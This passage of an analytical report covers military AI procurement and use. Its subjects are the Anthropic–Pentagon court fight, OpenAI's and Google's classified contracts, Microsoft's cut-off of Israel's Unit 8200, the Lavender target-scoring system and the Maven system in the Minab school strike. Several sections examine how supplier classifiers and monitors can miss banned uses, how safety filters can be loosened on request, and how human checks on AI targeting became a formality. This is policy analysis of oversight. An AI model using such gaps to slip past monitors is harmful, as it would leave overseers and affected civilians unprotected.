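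The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Such uncertainty is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but it does not alone justify a designation. To justify one, the government also argued to Lin that the department could cancel its own contract with Anthropic and still receive Claude inside another contractor's product. Lin answered that Michael's assessment never mentioned this problem and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suspended or debarred companies. Her second point is not conclusive, because the rule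 she cited has an exception for commercial off-the-shelf products, which might cover Claude. But the Justice Department had also told her that the defence department did not need the 2011 designation to instruct contractors not to use Claude. That instruction would solve most of the problem without labelling anyone a security risk.

Technology companies mostly supported Anthropic. TechNet, CCIA and two other trade associations joined the D.C. Circuit case in March, and the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), a submission from outsiders with an interest in the outcome, followed in April. In a brief to Lin's court, trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and feared that their members could face similar treatment without "findings or process". After the September ruling, CCIA argued that the judges had turned a defence against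 foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers. CCIA has a commercial interest in this argument because its members sell to the government and want to set their own terms.

The argument is still persuasive. If refusing a term can lead to exclusion, a supplier cannot negotiate freely, because the department can threaten a designation whenever talks go badly. The threat could also make the military's AI less safe, because a company that knows its model is unreliable at some task would have a reason to keep quiet instead of writing a restriction into the contract. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned Lin that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology might fail.

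Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit also included 149 former judges, a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The officers' involvement shows that some people with military experience did not share the department's view of the threat.

### The appeals

Both rulings stand for now because neither court can overrule the other. Lin's decision blocks the 2011 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the department can still keep Claude out of its own information systems, even when a contractor would supply it.

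On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have the same three judges or the full court rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading confers "virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's. Anthropic had received Hegseth's formal determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

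The request was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are not much evidence for a forecast, and full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear cases.

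In April, the government appealed Lin's March temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal of Lin's August decision would also go to the Ninth Circuit, but none had been reported by late November.

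## OpenAI's hosted safeguards and Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli unit

After Anthropic delivered Claude to the US defence department, it could not see how officers used the model or block their requests. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Under that agreement, OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and runs the safeguards around them, so it can, in principle, notice a banned use and stop it. According to the Guardian, an Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft also ran the computers in that case, but it cut the unit off only after the newspaper published the story.

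### OpenAI's three limits

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February, lists three "red lines". The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to Anthropic's bans. OpenAI nevertheless claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, saying that other companies had weakened their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

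The first extra safeguard is cloud-only deployment. OpenAI does not install its models on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is plausible for a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists this ability as one of the main reasons for building such weapons.

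But a weapon with a working link could receive instructions from a distant data centre. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike is as much a part of the weapon as the drone that delivers the explosive. On that view, a cloud model that chose a target and sent the coordinates to a drone would be part of the weapon, even if the drone carried no OpenAI software. Keeping the model off the drone therefore rules out only one kind of autonomous weapon.

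The second safeguard is a set of classifiers, filters that check for signs of banned use. OpenAI runs and updates them, and says they let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is the biggest practical difference from Claude Gov, whose monitor records scores that Anthropic cannot read. But a classifier can only assess what passes through the system. If an analyst asks the model to find the numbers that appear in two lists of phone calls, the request looks the same whether the lists belong to foreign arms dealers or to protesters in Ohio. OpenAI has not explained in its published account what the classifiers check for or what happens after one flags a request.

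The third safeguard is people with security clearances. OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, and the company's safety researchers are "in the loop". They could supply context that a classifier lacks, such as where the phone lists came from. OpenAI does not say how many there are, whether they read requests, or whether they can halt a use they object to or only advise against it. The power to halt a use would be close to the operational veto that the department accused Anthropic of wanting.

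As a last resort, OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, which it does not expect.

### The clause on autonomous weapons

The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than its red lines. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those for which the same rules already require a person's approval.

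Suppose the department wants a GPT model to direct a group of armed drones without a person choosing each target. OpenAI's red line forbids this, but the clause forbids it only if another rule requires human control of those drones. The obvious place to look for such a rule is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the contract cites by name.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

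The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the version that the contract cites, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service points out that it does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. The directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a human-supervised weapon, an operator can watch and stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a guided missile that finds its own way to a chosen ship, attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

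All these weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, and the amount of judgement can vary with the weapon and the setting. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and whether doing so complies with the law of war, but they don't have to control it manually. A commander who releases drones over a defined area for two hours, with orders to attack tanks, might meet this standard even though nobody selects the individual tanks.

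OpenAI's clause applies only where a rule requires "human control", whereas the directive requires human judgement. A court might treat the two phrases as equivalent, but a government lawyer could reasonably argue that the directive never requires control in the contract's sense. If that argument succeeded, the ban on directing autonomous weapons would cover little unless another law or policy required control.

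The directive is stricter about testing and approval. The department must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further input from an operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before use. One of the three who must approve development is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the failed talks with Anthropic. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need".

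The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The department can class a language model that ranks targets for an officer as decision support, so the model may be exempt from all the directive's tests. The boundary is disputed, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has shown that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

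Even the department's description of the directive can mislead. An official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that a person selects the targets, but the directive also provides for weapons that don't need a person to do so.

### The order to rewrite the directive

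In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, wrote to Hegseth to warn that a hasty revision could get American troops, allies and civilians killed, and that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating poorly tested weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked for answers by 26 June. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress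 should write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

The department can change the directive without approval from Congress or OpenAI, though it must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days and explain its reasons. If the clause in OpenAI's contract refers to whatever policy is in force at the time, the department can loosen the clause by rewriting its own rules.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into statute and require a way for operators to intervene and take manual control, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress enacted those terms, the stricter law would instead give OpenAI's clause a clear legal requirement to refer to. The House committee's version left more to the department.

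### Does the contract fix the rules of 2023?

OpenAI says later changes in law or policy do not matter, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". When a user on X asked which words had that effect, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

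*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published contract excerpts do not freeze the law. Courts normally judge an act by the law in force when it takes place. Parties who want the law of an earlier date to apply can write a "freezing clause", found mostly in international investment contracts, but the published excerpts contain none. The sentence about Directive 3000.09 gives the directive's date, but Howard and Versweyveld read it as a description of existing policy that adds no obligation.

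Howard and Versweyveld also rely on Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free travel for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held in 1911 that the railway no longer had to honour the promise. In *Winstar*, a 1996 case about failing savings banks, the contracts required the banks to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Court read this to include statutes passed later. They conclude that the government cannot use a contract to give up its power to make law.

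That conclusion is right, but OpenAI's situation would differ from that of the Mottleys, who wanted something that a new law had forbidden. OpenAI's difficulty would arise if a new policy allowed more than the old one, and such a policy would not make it illegal for the department to keep a stricter promise to one supplier. The department could adopt looser rules for every other system and still follow the 2023 directive whenever it used OpenAI's models. Anthropic's two bans worked in much the same way, since they forbade some uses that might have been lawful. In *Winstar* itself, the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises, although the new law stood.

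The main issue is whether the department made such a promise, and Howard and Versweyveld have the better argument on this. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would help only if the department had shared that intention.

OpenAI's best evidence is the sentence that cites the directive by date. Under it, any use of AI in these weapons "must undergo" rigorous testing, which sounds like an obligation, and the parties had little reason to add a date unless they meant that version. But even if a court agreed, the date would preserve only the testing requirement, not a duty to keep a person in control of a weapon that had passed its tests.

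Other specialists quoted by Howard and Versweyveld were also sceptical. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the department can "change its own policies whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who had called the language that follows "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing". OpenAI has published only excerpts, so the full contract might contain stronger terms, though OpenAI would have had good reason to publish them when defending the deal.

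### The surveillance amendment

OpenAI and the department amended the agreement on 2 March, three days after announcing it. The original text ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the ban extends to personal data the government buys. That is a substantial improvement, because Anthropic's complaint about existing law centred on purchased data.

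The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" allow surveillance that nobody planned. For example, an analyst using the model to study a foreign suspect's messages may also learn a great deal about the suspect's American relatives.

OpenAI also says the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI quotes does not include this commitment. The amendment did not change the clause on autonomous weapons.

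### Google's classified agreement

In late April 2026 Google amended an existing contract so that the department could use its Gemini models on classified networks. Google has not published the terms, which are known mainly through an account by The Information, a technology news site, that other outlets repeated. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the agreement is more permissive than OpenAI's.

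| Term | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | The system "should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance; the condition about human oversight may apply to this too |
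| Safety settings | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help to adjust them at the government's request |

Google's weapons clause is broader than OpenAI's in one respect: it mentions target selection and does not depend on another rule requiring human control. But its "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the wording PYMNTS quotes begins with an agreement that the system is "not intended for" these uses, which reads more like a shared expectation than a prohibition. 9to5Google reports that Google also gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

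The term about safety settings matters more. If the model refuses a request or a filter blocks it, the government can ask Google to change the setting, and Google has agreed to help. The reports describe no grounds for Google to decline. A deployer that can have the filters loosened is restrained mainly by the contract and the law, even if the supplier still runs the system.

Google told 9to5Google that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Almost 600 of its employees signed an open letter against the deal, but management went ahead, according to Fortune (2026). In 2018 a staff revolt had led Google to give up its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The company still turns down some military work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest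 to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, as Tom's Hardware reports, citing Bloomberg. Google can enforce a refusal to build something without seeing any classified requests.

### A government policy against supplier control

Trump's June memorandum could restrict the safeguards that make OpenAI's arrangement stronger than Anthropic's. It orders security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that their staff depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A classifier prevents use of the system when it blocks a request. OpenAI also reserves the right to update its classifiers, and an update that blocks more requests could count as a material modification.

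The two documents may be compatible, because the department knew about the classifiers when it signed and could treat its signature as approval. But the White House directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. An introduction to commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes this as a duty to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to keep its classifiers from blocking much. Google's agreement to adjust its filters on request fits the memorandum more easily.

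The government's concern is legitimate, since officers need to know in advance how a system will behave during an attack. The department could test each new filter before it goes live. It could also let the filter alert OpenAI's cleared staff without blocking anything, though the company would then depend on those staff to object in time.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's experience with Israel shows that a supplier can run the computers and still know little about what a customer does with them. In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, and some Microsoft employees protested against the company's role in the war in Gaza. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software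 on their own servers or devices.

On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported a use of Azure that this caveat did not cover. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, had intercepted millions of ordinary phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and used AI there to analyse the audio, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. The unit collected the calls with its own equipment, but the recordings were on Microsoft's computers in the Netherlands.

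Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and said its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company had found evidence to support "elements" of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The New Arab went further than Smith, reporting that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

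His caution reflects what the investigators were able to examine. They read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. Such records can show how much storage a customer pays for, where the data is and which AI services the customer runs, but not what is in the recordings. They also give little indication of whether an archive holds intercepted calls or satellite pictures.

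Microsoft owned the servers, so it was mainly a promise of customer privacy that kept it from inspecting the data. Smith described that privacy as a principle equal to the ban on mass surveillance, and said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The promise protects customers such as hospitals, which would not want Microsoft to open their patient files whenever a newspaper made an allegation about them. But it gives the same protection to an intelligence agency that stores other people's conversations, and the people recorded have no contract with Microsoft.

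The cut-off came seven weeks after the Guardian's article, which gave Unit 8200 time to move the calls. The unit appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to an extract from the Guardian's later report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. JNS repeated the claim, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions. If the sources were right, Microsoft's cut-off did not end the surveillance.

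Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and Smith said the review was still under way.

### What control of the servers is worth

OpenAI's arrangement is designed to avoid the limitation Microsoft faced after promising not to look at its customer's content. OpenAI's classifiers are supposed to examine how the department uses the models. If they work as OpenAI says, the company could detect an obvious breach on the day it happened, without relying on a journalist to report it.

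OpenAI would also have more control over its customer than Microsoft had. Unit 8200 could copy its recordings elsewhere, but the defence department cannot copy a model that exists only on a service OpenAI controls, so it would lose the model if OpenAI ended access. But it could give the same task to Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, since both companies have also accepted any lawful use on classified networks. The work might stop for a few days, or longer if other systems depended on OpenAI's model, as some had on Claude.

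OpenAI's promise of monitoring is harder for outsiders to check than Microsoft's cut-off was. Microsoft named the kinds of records it had examined and disabled services that the customer would notice losing. OpenAI says it can verify compliance, but the requests are classified, and the employees who read them could face prosecution for describing them publicly. If the classifiers never flag a banned use, the department may be following the rules, or the classifiers may be missing breaches.

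A security-cleared inspector independent of both sides could test this by submitting banned requests disguised as routine work, counting how many the classifiers caught, and publishing the rate without revealing any operation. OpenAI's published account of the agreement does not mention such an inspector.

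## The Lavender target-scoring system in Gaza

The Israeli army developed Lavender for its own use, so no outside company could withdraw it, as OpenAI and Microsoft can withdraw a service from a military customer. Lavender reportedly scored the residents of Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and the army used the scores to list people for air strikes. The main limit on it was a workflow rule requiring an intelligence officer to establish that each person was a lawful target. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports that this rule lost most of its force within weeks of the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

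Abraham's account rests on six Israeli intelligence officers who used AI to generate targets during the war. He does not name them, so outsiders cannot question them or confirm what each one did, and the army denies their main claims. Some of the best-known details, including the time spent on each name, come from a single senior officer whom Abraham calls B.

### From resemblance to a list

Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely they fit patterns shared by confirmed militants. According to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with an international law researcher and a computer scientist about their paper on Lavender, the program reportedly learned from examples of confirmed militants only, a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Programs that sort people into two groups usually learn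 from examples of both. Lavender's data reportedly include phone locations, camera footage, payments and family ties.

A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the agency that stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. These are weak clues in a war, because families flee their homes and relatives share phones.

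Scores produce targets only when someone sets a cut-off and treats everyone above it as a suspect. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said that his staff rank the results and "determine the threshold", and that people make the eventual decisions. The book says the same about decisions to attack.

### How officers stopped checking

Before this war, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior militants, whom it might kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the target's role, find the address and confirm that the target was there. Officers could manage these checks for a few dozen people. After 7 October, according to Abraham's sources, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people it had not routinely tracked.

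At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave general approval to adopt the lists. From then on, the sources said, officers were to treat a listing much like an order, and did not have to ask why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

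The remaining check was whether the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, sometimes just listening to a voice, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate check of expected civilian deaths followed.

What this check covered matters more than how short it was. B. said the most common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. An officer asked only to confirm that the voice was male would approve that target however long he listened. B.'s caseload does not explain why the checks were so short, since he handled dozens of names a day, which at 20 seconds each would normally take less than an hour.

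A mistake about one man could kill his whole household. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a suspect entered his family home. Two sources said the army allowed strikes on junior suspects that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, though B. said the number went up and down.

Commanders also wanted more targets. B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team to produce more. Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of strikes had dropped.

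In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of similar pressure from senior leaders. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The essay is openly partisan and accuses Israel of genocide, but the exchange fits what B. described. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. That total includes buildings as well as people, so it does not show how many strikes began with Lavender.

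### What the reported numbers imply

B. said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 10 per cent of them were errors, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working eight-hour days with no days off would need a little over six weeks. The longer checks would have slowed the strikes considerably, but they were possible.

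The 3,700 figure is an estimate of people wrongly listed, not of people wrongly killed, and its accuracy depends on the sample used. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error would put the true number between about 2,400 and 5,000.

A bigger uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. The sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed many civilians. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the staff checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have marked a civil defence worker as correctly identified, and the share of those selected whom the army had no right to attack could have been well above 10 per cent. The check for male voices would have removed errors only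 where the system had picked a woman.

### Why a lower cut-off produces more errors

An invented town of 10,000 people, 250 of them militants, shows what happens when an army lowers the cut-off.

| Cut-off | People listed | Militants | Others | Share listed in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 80 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| 70 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 50% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 adds 110 militants and 190 other people to the list. The people who most resemble known militants are already on it, so each step down brings in weaker matches from a mostly civilian population. The exact numbers depend on the system, but the share of errors will rise whenever lower scores are less reliable than higher ones, as they should be if the scores are informative.

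A high cut-off also has a drawback. At 90, the army would miss 160 of the town's 250 militants, so a commander who counts only the militants found will always see a reason to lower it. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, describes the same trade-off in facial recognition, where lowering the threshold catches more real matches but also produces more false ones.

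An accuracy test is therefore valid only for the cut-off at which it was done. If the army in this example had tested its list at 90 and then lowered the cut-off to 70, officers relying on the old result would expect 40 errors among the 400 names, not the actual 200. To know the error rate in Gaza, the army would have needed to test a new sample every time it changed the cut-off.

B. said the bar depended on how the army defined a Hamas operative as well as on a numerical cutoff. At times the army used a broader definition, he said, and the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. He added that it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, so it is unclear how many of them the army attacked.

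### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 that its AI tools only help officers identify targets and that an analyst must examine each target independently. The IDF went further in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it used AI to pick out militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said that what the newspaper called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people officers could attack.

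The 2023 lecture is hard to reconcile with that denial. Its slides showed a machine that learned the features of known Hamas operatives and rated other Palestinians by how closely they matched. The speaker said the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. This evidence does not depend on Abraham's anonymous officers, and is good reason to believe the army had a scoring system. But the lecture came before the war, so it cannot confirm how officers used the scores in October 2023.

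The two accounts of the human check may be compatible, because the IDF's reply describes what its directives require of analysts, while the officers describe what they did. Commanders can accept a 20-second examination even when a written rule requires an independent one. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and what intelligence they opened would help settle the matter, but the army has not released them.

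### The duty to verify a target

International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Article 50 requires them to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Israel has not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state.

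"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the law sets no minimum time for checking a target and no maximum error rate. A soldier who sees a rocket crew preparing to fire may have only seconds. There is usually more time when a suspect is asleep at home, and according to Abraham's sources, the army preferred to strike junior militants at home.

One of the officers defended the short check by saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". He thought only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time. A government could add that how much checking is feasible depends on how many analysts it has. But the army created much of the shortage by deciding to pursue tens of thousands of junior suspects at once. It could have attacked fewer people or attacked more slowly. The duty to verify targets would mean little if an army could reduce it by adding more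 people to its list.

B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People make mistakes when they are grieving or angry, and without an error rate for the army's older method, nobody can say it was more accurate than Lavender. But the law applies to each attack, so if an analyst could easily have discovered that a militant's phone now belonged to his brother, the accuracy of the rest of the list does not excuse bombing the brother.

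The army also has to use the right definition of a target. The IDF holds that membership of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, makes a person a lawful target. The Red Cross counts only members whose continuous function is to fight. Under either definition, a civil defence worker does not become a target merely by working for the Hamas government. A list that includes such workers is wrong by the IDF's own definition, even if the software did what its trainers asked.

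Ben Daniel objects that the law applies to each attack separately, so applying it reveals little about the overall result when an army produces thousands of targets. Thousands of individual approvals can indeed hide a pattern, but the duty to verify also applies to whoever designs the process. A commander who approves a procedure knowing it will miss a common type of mistake has made a decision about every strike that follows.

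### What later work has established

Most scholarship since 2024 analyses the original reports and adds few new facts about Lavender. Andersin warns that the reporting is limited and hard to verify, and concludes that commanders need enough time to check targets generated by an algorithm. Woodcock and Rehak (June 2026) argue that using the system leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. Their legal reasoning is strong if officers used the scores as Abraham reports, but it cannot prove that they did. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarian power, lists a 10 per cent error margin among Lavender's features and cites earlier publications for it. Such repetition can make one reported sample look like several independent findings.

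Some accounts have also changed the numbers slightly. Andersin and a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, refer to "at least" 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks, but B. gave 37,000 as the peak and said the total kept changing with the definition of an operative.

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony in September 2026. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. That is many more than the original six, but the film is not a fully independent check because Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation and the directors had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in earlier articles.

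The IDF rejected the film's allegations on 11 September and said that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or whether they had served. Three days later its chief ordered an inquiry into whether someone had leaked classified material to the film-makers (Ben Kimon, *‘Blood libel’*, 2026). The inquiry suggests that the army thought some of the sources might be genuine, though it does not prove their testimony true. By 1 October the army was attributing the film's claims to uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence personnel (i24NEWS, *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'*, 2026). It again denied letting AI select targets (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026).

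The original officers also disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One, whom Abraham calls E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. But the general approval to adopt Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source said that a few weeks later the tracking systems included everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the army may have struck far fewer than the 37,000 people on the list. The public still has no count of how many people on the list the army killed, or how many it had listed by mistake.

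## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Like the Israeli military using Lavender in Gaza, the US military had software that proposed targets and a rule that people must approve them. Lavender's scores were guesses about individuals, but the school was on the US target list because of an outdated database entry from when the building belonged to a naval base.

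### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is a planning program that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google left in 2018. Its three main functions, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, are generating possible targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage after a strike. To find targets, it cross-references the military's classified databases with public information. Some of its parts are specialised models, such as those that detect objects in satellite pictures.

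Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven replaces "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult separately. An officer can now identify a target and choose how to attack it by clicking on a screen, as Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven also suggests which unit is best placed to strike.

Formally, all of this is decision support. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes him as saying on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds.

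### Two accounts of Claude's role

Military users have had Claude inside Maven since late 2024, but sources disagree about what it did there.

Some accounts describe Claude as part of the system that proposes targets. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance while the military was planning the war. The Post also cites two people familiar with Maven's use, who said that pairing it with Claude had sped up the campaign. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

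Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes it as an add-on that helps Maven's other modules work together and does not recommend targets. Much of Maven is older than any large language model. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scans and summarises documents. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* falls between the two views and reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

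The disagreement may be partly about words. If Claude reads 40 intelligence reports and gives an officer a summary that mentions ten sites, one observer could say it summarised documents and another that it found ten targets. The Decoder's figure is also close to the number of targets US forces struck that day, so it may credit Claude with the output of the whole targeting process. The narrower accounts are somewhat more convincing because they explain more of how the software works. But Anthropic, Palantir and Centcom declined to comment to The Washington Post, and nobody has shown publicly that Claude handled the entry for the school. Anthropic's terms for defence work would have allowed Claude either to summarise documents or to find targets.

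### The six targeting steps

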